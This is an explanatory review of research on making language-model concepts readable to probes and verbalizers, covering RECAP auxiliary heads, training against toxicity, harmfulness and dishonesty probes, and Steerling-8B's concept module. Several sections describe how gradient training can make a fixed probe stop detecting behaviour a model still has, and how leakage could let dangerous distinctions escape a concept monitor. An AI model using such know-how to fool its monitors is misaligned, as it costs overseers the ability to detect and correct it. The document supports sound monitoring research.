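*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) turns the readable objective into a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). The method responds to a problem with verbalizers, language models that describe an activation in words. Researchers usually score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Descriptions from a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto replaced specific claims in them with false ones, the score dropped noticeably for only about 2% of the claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share may be higher, but a description can score well even when some of its details are wrong.

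Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the rebuilt activation depended on didn't help. Dingeto also tried training the model to bring its activations closer to their rebuilt versions, which made things worse. The rebuilt versions lack many details, so this training removed those details from the model, and even fresh probes could no longer read them.

RECAP therefore takes its targets from outside the model. Linear heads read the activation at one layer and predict facts about the text that a program can check. The model's weights $\theta$ and the heads' weights $\phi$ train together:

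$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal L_\phi\big(h(\theta),y\big).$$

Dingeto uses the term "designated content" for the facts that the heads have to predict. A head could adapt to quirks of the model it trains with, so all the reported readability figures come from fresh probes.

### Stories with known contents

The first tests used small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story filled five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The heads read layer 4 at a position after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. In a second set of stories, about a marketplace, the template and the reading position varied.

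In all five runs, fresh probes read the designated slots with 100% accuracy, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. In the marketplace models without RECAP, probes read some slots with only 55–72% accuracy. The heads never learned to predict the activity or the ending, which was expected because the activation can't contain a word chosen at random later in the story.

New verbalizers also became more accurate. Given a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the verbalizer for an ordinary model described Mia at a market with a mirror, while the one for the RECAP model got all three details right. Across the RECAP runs, verbalizers stated the designated slots correctly almost every time.

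Dingeto then built a monitor that compared the verbalizer's statements with fresh probes and flagged a statement if a probe was more than 90% confident in a different value. For the ordinary model, 733 of 1,200 statements about the first three slots were false. The monitor flagged 27 of them, with no false alarms, because the probes were rarely that confident in any value. For the RECAP model, the probes were confident enough to check all 1,200 statements, but none was false. This single-run test shows that RECAP let the monitor check more statements, but it couldn't show whether the monitor would catch more false ones.

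### Words in Pythia-160M

Real text has no fixed slots, so Dingeto used words as targets when continuing the pretraining of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Heads attached to layer 6 predicted which words from a list of content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which of them, if any, was eight tokens back. A program can compute both labels from the text. Each run used 500 million tokens, and a comparison run used the same data in the same order without these heads.

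The next table shows how well fresh probes detected whether the designated words were present. The added loss is the increase in loss on held-out text relative to the comparison run. "Balanced" refers to a correction for rare words.

| Designated words | Head loss | Weight $w$ | Added loss (nats) | Fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
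| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An added loss of 0.010 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Over three pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval went from $-0.015$ to $0.034$, so the true reduction for 64 words could be zero or more than 3%. For 512 words, the added loss of 0.14 to 0.20 nats means 13–18% less probability, which is a lot for a general-purpose model. An activation at this layer has only 768 entries, and keeping 512 words linearly readable may leave too little room for everything else. But the 512-word runs also gave the heads ten times the weight, so the number of words may not explain all of the difference.

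The choice of layer and head mattered less. A linear head on layer 9 raised the AUC from 0.77–0.79 to 0.95–0.98 and again increased the model's loss by about 0.01 nats. A small nonlinear head on layer 6 worked about as well as a linear one but increased the loss by 0.09 nats.

### A low head loss with nothing to read

With 512 words and no balancing, the head's loss became low, but none of the words became readable to fresh probes. Most of the words were rare, so the head could achieve a low loss by always predicting that they were absent.

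Suppose a word appears in 1% of passages. A head that ignores the activation and always predicts a 1% chance of the word has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.69 if it always predicts 50%. Reading the activation perfectly would lower the loss by only another 0.056, so this loss does little to train the model to make the word readable.

Dingeto fixed this by multiplying the loss on passages that contain a word by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a limit of 100. For the word in the example, the best constant guess is now about 50%, with a loss of 1.38. Reading the activation can reduce the loss by up to 1.38, about 25 times as much as before. With this weighting, fresh probes reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99 across the 512 words.

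The problem also appeared with 64 words when the head had less weight. With the unbalanced loss, lowering $w$ from 1.0 to 0.3 cut the AUC to 0.79–0.81, about the same as without heads. The other target, identifying the word eight tokens back, has no such shortcut. Even at a weight of 0.03, fresh probes identified that word 95% of the time, with no measurable harm to the model, compared with about 12% on the model without heads.

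A developer who trains a harmfulness head on ordinary traffic could easily make the same mistake, because harmful requests are rare. The training curve would look good even if the head classified everything as harmless. Only a fresh probe, tested on held-out harmful and harmless requests, would reveal the failure.

### Checking a verbalizer's claims

Dingeto also trained verbalizers for the Pythia models and used fresh probes to check the verbalizers' claims about which words had appeared in the text. The probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the comparison model. On the RECAP model, the probes could flag 93% of the false claims, and 87% of their flags were correct.

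The two monitors judged different claims, because each model had its own verbalizer. With RECAP, 44% of the claimed words had occurred, compared with 6% without it. Part of the gap in AUC could therefore come from one set of claims being easier to judge. Still, the fresh-probe tests, which used the same passages for both models, found a difference in the same direction.

Even when the probe could read a concept, the verbalizer was less reliable than the probe. When Dingeto set the probe to find as many of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the words the probe reported were correct, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizer. A larger second model and several other changes to the verbalizer's training did not close this gap. If a developer makes harmfulness readable to a linear probe, the probe is therefore the safest tool for reading it.

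The benefit was also limited to the designated words. For the next 64 words in the ranking, which the heads had never predicted, the monitor's AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without. This difference could be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect a gain of about 0.07. A developer therefore has to choose the concepts in advance. If these results carry over to safety concepts, a head for harmful requests would not help a monitor detect deception.

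### Removing the heads

Developers usually fine-tune a model several times after pretraining, and each later stage could omit the heads. To test the effect of omitting them, Dingeto continued training the 64-word RECAP model on 131 million tokens of web text with only the language-modelling loss. Dingeto fitted new probes at each stage, and the table shows their results.

| Training steps without heads | AUC for designated words | Accuracy for the word eight tokens back |
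|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| Comparison model after 2,000 | 0.77–0.79 | 14% |

Most of the gain was gone after 250 steps. The same loss occurred on new text from the original training distribution, so the change of data wasn't the cause. A fixed probe can lose accuracy during fine-tuning even when the information is still there, and Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, proposes to fix this by realigning the activations. But newly fitted probes also failed here, so outdated probes don't fully explain the loss.

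Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the readability. After 2,000 steps, the AUC for the designated words was 0.85–0.90, and accuracy for the word eight tokens back was 89%. Dingeto ran each of these tests once and did not measure how the occasional head loss affected language modelling.

The rapid loss makes sense if the model makes little use of what the heads preserve. When Dingeto altered the activation at the layer that the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed, with an effect of about 0.003. RECAP can therefore show that an activation contains some content, but not that the model relies on it. Once the heads are gone, nothing in the training loss favours keeping that content readable. A harmfulness head might do better, since a model that refuses harmful requests has to use some signal of harmfulness, but that may not be the signal the head reads.

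### What labels for harmfulness and deception would need

A program can label every position in 500 million tokens with the words that came before it, but to label harmfulness, a person or another model has to judge each text. If a classifier supplies the labels, the head learns the classifier's judgments, including its mistakes. A classifier that marks medical discussions of poison as harmful would train the model to represent them the same way as requests to poison someone. The labels would also have to cover role-play, code and several languages, for the reasons given in the theory of context-dependent targets.

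Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, used harmfulness labels in a related way. For models that take images as well as text, they trained a soft prompt, a short series of vectors inserted into the model's text as if they were words. Alongside it, they trained a logistic classifier on the final layer to tell harmful queries from benign ones. They included the classifier's loss in the total loss, partly to make the activations for the two kinds of query easier to distinguish. The model's own weights stayed fixed, so this is a much more limited intervention than RECAP. They measured how often attacks succeeded and how useful the model remained, and neither measure shows whether a fresh probe would read harmfulness better.

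Developers may not need to label every training example. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a method that fixes in advance where a chosen concept should lie in the activation space, using labels for less than 0.1% of the training examples per concept. However, that experiment used an autoencoder, and a language model has to represent far more concepts at once.

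Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends, which the text alone doesn't show. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a researcher also needs evidence of how the model would have acted in other circumstances, since many acts that look deceptive could be reflexes or responses to cues. A stick insect, for example, misleads birds without planning to. As a workaround, the paper suggests labeling lies without trying to establish intent.

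Even this simpler label is hard to use with a RECAP-style head. Whether a word occurred in a passage never changes, but a model's beliefs can change during training, so a statement labelled as a lie early in training might later be an honest mistake. The researcher would have to keep testing the model's beliefs and relabelling its statements. If they used an existing lie detector for this, any lies it missed would be labelled as honest answers in the training data.

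### Choosing replies with a probe

Most work with safety concepts has used the other objective, a low probe score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two forms of this objective on Gemma-3-1B. They used the model without alignment training because the aligned version rarely wrote anything toxic. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They fitted each probe on 500 replies, using the average activation at layer 20.

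In the first version, the probe only chose the training examples. For each of 10,000 comments, the model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, $y^+$, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one, $y^-$. The team used 70% of these pairs for training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right).$$

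Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss doesn't include the probe's score.

For comparison, the team used the text classifier to choose the pairs. The results cover three kinds of probe: training probes, which were used to choose the pairs; held-out probes, which were fitted before training but not used in it; and fresh probes, which were fitted after training. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

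| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.78 | 37.18 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.35 | 37.03 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.42 | 36.91 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. All three methods reduced that share, the text classifier slightly more than the probes. But toxicity was much easier to read after training with probes. A newly trained probe reached an AUC of 0.926 when one probe had chosen the pairs and 0.992 when ten had, compared with 0.770 after training with the text classifier.

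Wehner and Fritz suggest that this is because preference training teaches the model to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. When a probe chooses the preferred replies, the features it reads help the model tell the two apart, so training favors keeping those features. Choosing replies with a text classifier does not favor them in this way.

There are reasons to doubt this. The probes learned toxicity from the text classifier's labels, so pairs chosen by the probes should differ in much the same way as pairs chosen by the classifier. The test set also changed with the model, because the probes were tested on the trained model's own replies. After training with the text classifier, few replies were toxic, and those the classifier still labelled toxic may have been borderline cases, which are hard for any probe to classify. If the team fitted new probes on 500 replies, as it had the original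 probes, only about 55 of those replies would have been toxic.

Wehner and Fritz also ran each condition with only one random seed, and they describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. A large gap, such as 0.770 versus 0.992, is less likely to be pure chance, but without repeated runs there is no way to tell how much of it would remain.

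### Penalising the score directly

In the second version, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, as in $\mathcal L_{\text{low}}$ with $\lambda = 1$. This could suit a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media posts without copying their tone. The probes stayed fixed, and the team used them in turn when there were ten.

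| Penalty | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 33.28 | 34.20 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.45 | 33.90 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 33.57 | 34.00 |

The penalty had little effect on toxicity. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. In a side experiment, the same ten-probe setting gave 37% and training without a penalty gave 40%, so results can differ by two points between runs. Raising $\lambda$ to 10, 100 and 1,000 gave 36%, 32% and 34%, with no clear trend.

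Newly trained probes detected toxicity about equally well in all three models, with AUCs from 0.957 to 0.973. The probes used in the penalty lost a little accuracy. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered the scores of all replies without changing their order. If so, resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

They conclude that preference training preserves readability better than a direct penalty does. The fresh probes don't really support this as a general rule. Probes fitted after the direct penalty did better (0.973) than those fitted after preference training with one probe (0.926), and preference training did better only with ten probes. The two versions also used different data, the model's own replies in one and other people's comments in the other, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the objective.

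### The same probe as a loss and as a reward

A later study made a cleaner comparison. When a model writes a reply $\tau$ and a probe gives it the score $z$, training can lower the average score in two ways, which correspond to the two parts of its gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E[z] = \mathbb E\big[z\,\nabla\ln\pi(\tau)\big] + \mathbb E\big[\nabla z\big].$$

The part with $\ln\pi$ makes high-scoring replies less likely. The part with $\nabla z$ changes a reply's activations, and therefore its score, without changing its words. If a developer uses the score only as a reward in reinforcement learning, the $\nabla z$ part is absent. Wehner and Fritz's direct penalty has only the $\nabla z$ part, because the comments are fixed.

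In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained two models to give fewer harmful answers: Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B without its refusal behaviour. They tested the probes on 1,000 fixed answers so that changes in the models' replies could not affect the comparison. When training passed gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a newly trained probe still reached 0.84–0.86. When training used the same probe as a reward instead, the original probe's AUC stayed at 0.84–0.86.

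They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to write arithmetic expressions that reach a target number, and used a probe's score to discourage the model from opening a forbidden file containing the target. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through the score, and to 0.87–0.90 when they did not. Newly trained probes scored 0.97–0.98 in every case. These results are averages over three seeds, whereas each harmfulness setting used only one.

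These results support part of what Wehner and Fritz found, because the original probes kept working better when no gradient passed through them. They don't support the idea that training against a text classifier makes concepts harder to read with a probe. Fel and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs chosen by a model that judged only the text, and the original probe's AUC was almost unchanged, at 0.86 on Mistral and 0.87 on Llama. The concept and models differed from Wehner and Fritz's, but this result fits the suspicion that their low AUC of 0.770 came partly from the replies they tested their probes on.

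### Dishonesty and continually updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the low-score objective was the only signal used to change the model's behaviour, and one of the concepts was dishonesty. For a reply with $T$ tokens and a probe score $z(h_t)$ at each, the loss was

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\,1+z(h_t)\big)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}},$$

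where positive scores mean that the probe detects the concept, and $\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original. A token adds nothing to the loss once its score is $-1$ or lower. The team kept refitting the probes to the changing model.

The dishonesty probes were trained on honest and dishonest examples from the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors. Qwen3-14B's honesty under pressure, measured on 100 prompts, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. The table shows the AUC of the best fresh linear probe before and after training. The last column is for training against 16 nonlinear probes.

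| Model and concept | Before | After, one linear probe | After, 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Training left the concepts about as readable as before, though for dishonesty there was almost no room for improvement. The test examples came from the same dataset as the probes' training examples, so both consisted of lies the model was instructed to tell. In earlier experiments, such lies were much easier to detect than lies learned in training. This is one of the few direct tests on deception, but it provides little evidence about strategic deception.

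A low score also contains no information about what the model should write instead. On harmful requests, the models rarely refused outright. Many replies were garbled, especially from Mistral, and in others the model reinterpreted the request, as when Llama answered a question about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The honesty training didn't have this side effect, and the replies stayed coherent.

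### The risk of losing an independent check

Training a model against a fixed probe can make the probe stop detecting a behaviour that the model still has. Many safety researchers therefore want to keep probes out of training and use them only to audit the finished model, much as a teacher keeps exam questions out of the practice material.

In the post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda accepts that this is the strongest objection but argues against a ban on research. He points out that developers already train on a model's behaviour, which is also an imperfect proxy for what they want, and argues that whether training on activations does more damage is an empirical question. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as an independent test. A reader replied that training on activations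 removes the deeper check that developers still have when they train only on behaviour.

Nanda expected regularly refitting the probe to be particularly risky, because it could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. The harmfulness and dishonesty results above are evidence against this for short fine-tuning runs, though a long run at a large company would apply far more optimization pressure. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral for 400 updates with gradients through the probe. The original probe's AUC fell to 0.30, but fresh linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87.

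The readable objective should carry less of this risk, since it doesn't reward the model for lowering the score of harmful text. But a developer may well combine the two objectives, using one loss to keep harmfulness readable and another to make harmful replies rarer. The developer would then need to fit a fresh probe after each round of training, on labelled examples that neither loss has used, because a good score from the attached head would be very weak evidence that harmfulness was still readable.

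## Building labelled concepts into the model

An auxiliary head can make a concept readable while the rest of the model ignores it. A concept bottleneck is stricter, because the model has to estimate a set of labelled concepts and base its final prediction on those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

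$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y,$$

where $\phi$ estimates the concepts $c$ from the input $x$, and $\psi$, often a weighted sum, predicts the answer $y$ from them. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request mentions a weapon with strength 0.9 and asks for instructions with strength 0.8. It might then compute a refusal score of $2(0.9) + 0.8 - 1.5 = 1.1$ and refuse. If the weapon turns out to be a water pistol, a person can set the first strength to 0, and the score falls to $-0.7$.

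Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening for image networks in the same year. It lets the prediction use the whole hidden layer. The method transforms the layer so that its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates it so that examples of each labelled concept lie mainly along one axis.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks to large language models, including chatbots meant to let users identify harmful content. For text classification, they used ChatGPT to define each dataset's concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow to supervise a model trained on web pages, code and scientific papers.

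### Leakage

A concept estimate can carry more information than its label describes. Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called leakage, in 2021. Suppose a model gives the concept "chemistry" a strength of 0.6 for ordinary chemistry questions and 0.9 for questions about nerve agents. Both values correctly indicate chemistry. But if the next layer multiplies the strength by 10 to compute the log-odds of refusing, the log-odds are 3 higher for the nerve agent questions, which makes the odds about 20 times higher. The model is using the "chemistry" concept to distinguish harmless from dangerous chemistry, which its label doesn't describe. Its "chemical weapons" concept could stay at zero for both kinds of question, so a monitor that reads that concept would miss the dangerous ones.

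Also in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the concepts in bottleneck models for images often didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a correctly named concept can still respond to unrelated features of the image.

Koh and colleagues could avoid leakage by training $\psi$ on the true labels instead of the model's estimates. Every chemistry question then has the value 1, so $\psi$ can't learn to treat 0.6 and 0.9 differently. For a language model this is hard to do throughout training, because the deployed model has no true labels and must use its own estimates.

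### Labelling a trillion tokens

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens with labels from an automatic system called Atlas, which they built in three stages:

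1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages (chunks) from 6.6 million documents. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. The team grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a small classifier on the results, and it labelled about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe content, roughly 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups and 8 are "alignment-relevant".

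A language model rated how well each label fitted its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the classifier's labels averaged only 2.94. A 3 means the concept is moderately present, and a 2 means a weak or tangential connection, which the team still counted as a success. Such labels may be good enough for learning broad topics, but a harmfulness monitor trained on them would learn to flag many texts that are only loosely related to harm.

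People found the concept names sensible. In a blind test on 34 concepts, they saw words typical of each concept and rated how well various names fitted. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. However, a good name doesn't guarantee that the classifier applies it to the right texts.

### The concept module and its losses

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output weights. At each token, it takes the activation $h$ and computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each labelled, or "known", concept and for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels. Each concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ for a known concept and $U_j$ for an unknown one. The module adds up the vectors, weighted by their strengths $k_i$ and $u_j$:

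$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ holds whatever the two sums miss. The output layer receives $\hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$. In the later stages of training, the module uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each token.

The training loss has four terms, which the team weighted equally. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ on the masked tokens.

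The concept loss trains the known strengths to match the labels. Since a label covers a whole chunk, the module first combines the strengths at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1-\prod_t (1-k_{c,t}), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^n\big[y_c\ln k_c^{\text{chunk}}+(1-y_c)\ln(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}})\big].$$

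Here $n$ is the number of known concepts, and $y_c$ is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 otherwise. Some of the zeros may be wrong, because the classifier may have missed the concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the labelled ones leave out. Let $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ be the known sum computed from the true labels instead of the estimated strengths, and let $\mathcal M$ be the set of masked tokens. The loss is

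$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal M}\big\lVert \hat u_t-(h_t-\hat k_t^{\text{GT}})\big\rVert^2.$$

Finally, the independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating the known part. If $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the values of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ at the masked tokens, after subtracting their averages, and $d$ is the size of the activation, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(|\mathcal M|-1)}\lVert\Psi^\top\Phi\rVert_F^2.$$

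During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head, so only the language-modelling and concept losses update the transformer itself. In the activations that a newly trained probe would read, Steerling-8B therefore resembles a model with 33,732 auxiliary heads on its last layer.

To reduce leakage, the team often replaced $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ when computing the output. They did this every time at the start, half the time by late pretraining and never by the end of the next training stage. In a smaller test model, stopping this replacement during pretraining lowered a language model's rating of how well the concept vectors matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

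### Splitting a word's score

Because the output layer computes weighted sums, the score of any token $y$ splits into parts:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ holds the token's output weights. As an invented example, let $h = (2.5, 1)$ and let the token "detonator" have weights $(2, 1)$, so its score is 6. Two known concepts are active. "Explosives" has strength 0.9 and vector $(2, 0)$, and "cooking" has strength 0.5 and vector $(0, 1)$. The unknown concepts add up to $(0.4, 0.2)$, which leaves a residual of $(0.3, 0.3)$.

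| Source | Vector | Contribution to "detonator" |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Cooking | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Total | (2.5, 1) | 6.0 |

The three parts add up to $h$ whatever concept strengths the module assigns, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. For example, if the module wrongly gave "explosives" a strength of 0, the residual would grow to $(2.1, 0.3)$ and contribute 4.5, and the total would still be 6. When the finished model runs without edits, its output is therefore the same as if the concept module were absent, so the module isn't a bottleneck in Koh's sense.

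A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry, that the model could look interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Removing a concept's vector shows how that vector affects the output, but gives little evidence of whether the model relied on the concept in earlier layers. In the example, removing the explosives vector lowers the score of "detonator" to 2.4, but subtracting $(1.8, 0)$ from the last activation of an ordinary model with the same output weights would have exactly the same effect.

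The team pushed the model to use its concepts by applying dropout to the residual during training. Dropout deletes random parts of the residual, so a model that relied on it would often do badly. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and was a true bottleneck. The team put the residual back because a test model trained without it did worse, scoring about 31% on the HellaSwag benchmark compared with 36% for one trained with it.

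Even without a residual, the model's prediction can depend on the unknown concepts, which people can name only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens they promote most. The concepts it identifies include British spellings, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. This method suits concepts tied to particular words, but an unknown concept that tracked whether the model was misleading someone would be much harder to spot, since a model can deceive using any words.

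The vector that writes a concept into the output may also differ from the direction the module uses to read it. When the team added concept vectors to the pretrained model's hidden layers, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition. Madsen and colleagues link this problem to rarer concepts. They later added a loss that trains the module to respond to such additions.

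### Does the design stop leakage?

Replacing estimates with true labels is the main defence against leakage through the known concepts, but it stops by the end of training. The concept loss also constrains the strengths only loosely, because once one token in a chunk has a strength near 1, the combined probability is near 1 and the strengths at the other tokens can take almost any value. A 100-token chunk about chemistry could therefore carry a lot of extra information in its "chemistry" strengths without raising the loss.

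The independence loss is meant to stop the unknown part from duplicating a known concept. Suppressing "explosives" would achieve little if an unknown concept had the same effect. The loss penalises only covariance, so a nonlinear copy can survive, as with LEACE. Madsen and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that the output layer is linear, and the choice is reasonable for splitting scores.

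The loss is also very weak for rare concepts. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance is 0.25 for a concept present at half of all tokens and about 0.0002 for one present at one token in 5,000. Since the loss squares the covariance, it penalises the same overlap about 1.6 million times less for the rare concept. Requests for dangerous information are probably this rare in pretraining text, so the unknown part could duplicate such a concept while barely increasing the loss.

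Ismail and colleagues came closest to testing for duplication directly. They fitted probes for the same concepts on the concept part of the representation and on the rest, and the probes on the concept part had a higher AUC at every model size. This does not rule out duplication, because if the AUCs were, say, 0.95 and 0.90, the rest would still contain most of the information. A developer would need to know whether probes on the rest do better than chance.

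### What happens with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to measure any loss in performance from the concept module. Two are ordinary families, one that predicts the next token and one that uses diffusion, as Steerling-8B does. The other two add the concept module to these designs. The researchers say the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the compute budgets at which they fitted their curves span only a factor of 17 for the ordinary families and 31 for those with concepts. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

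In each family, the best achievable loss fell roughly as a power of compute. Adding the module changed the exponent from $-0.060$ to $-0.070$ for next-token models and from $-0.053$ to $-0.072$ for diffusion models. The team describes this as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale. The fixed quantity is the change in exponent. Taken literally, the steeper curves mean that the gap in loss shrinks as compute grows. The team warns that the slopes are probably too steep, because the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it holds the small models back the most. There was no 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module to compare against, so the module's effect on loss at that size was not measured directly.

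The forecast for Steerling-8B was fairly good. Fits to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72.

The benchmark comparison is with older open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The average covers seven benchmarks, including the two shown in the table, general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
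|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of its peers and 16 below the best of them. The team attributes some of the weak results to a masking schedule that hid too much of the text late in pretraining, and others to too little maths and code, so the concept module may not be the cause.

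### Did the concepts become clearer?

The team measured interpretability in four ways. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss on held-out text. "Concept contribution" is the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts together,

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|},$$

which is 0.85 in the "detonator" example. "Known concept alignment" is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name. In the small models all four improved with compute. Larger models mainly improved the two losses, and more training text mainly improved the alignment.

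The next table follows Steerling-8B through pretraining, a shorter second stage on better data ("mid-training") and instruction tuning.

| Measure | Better if | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

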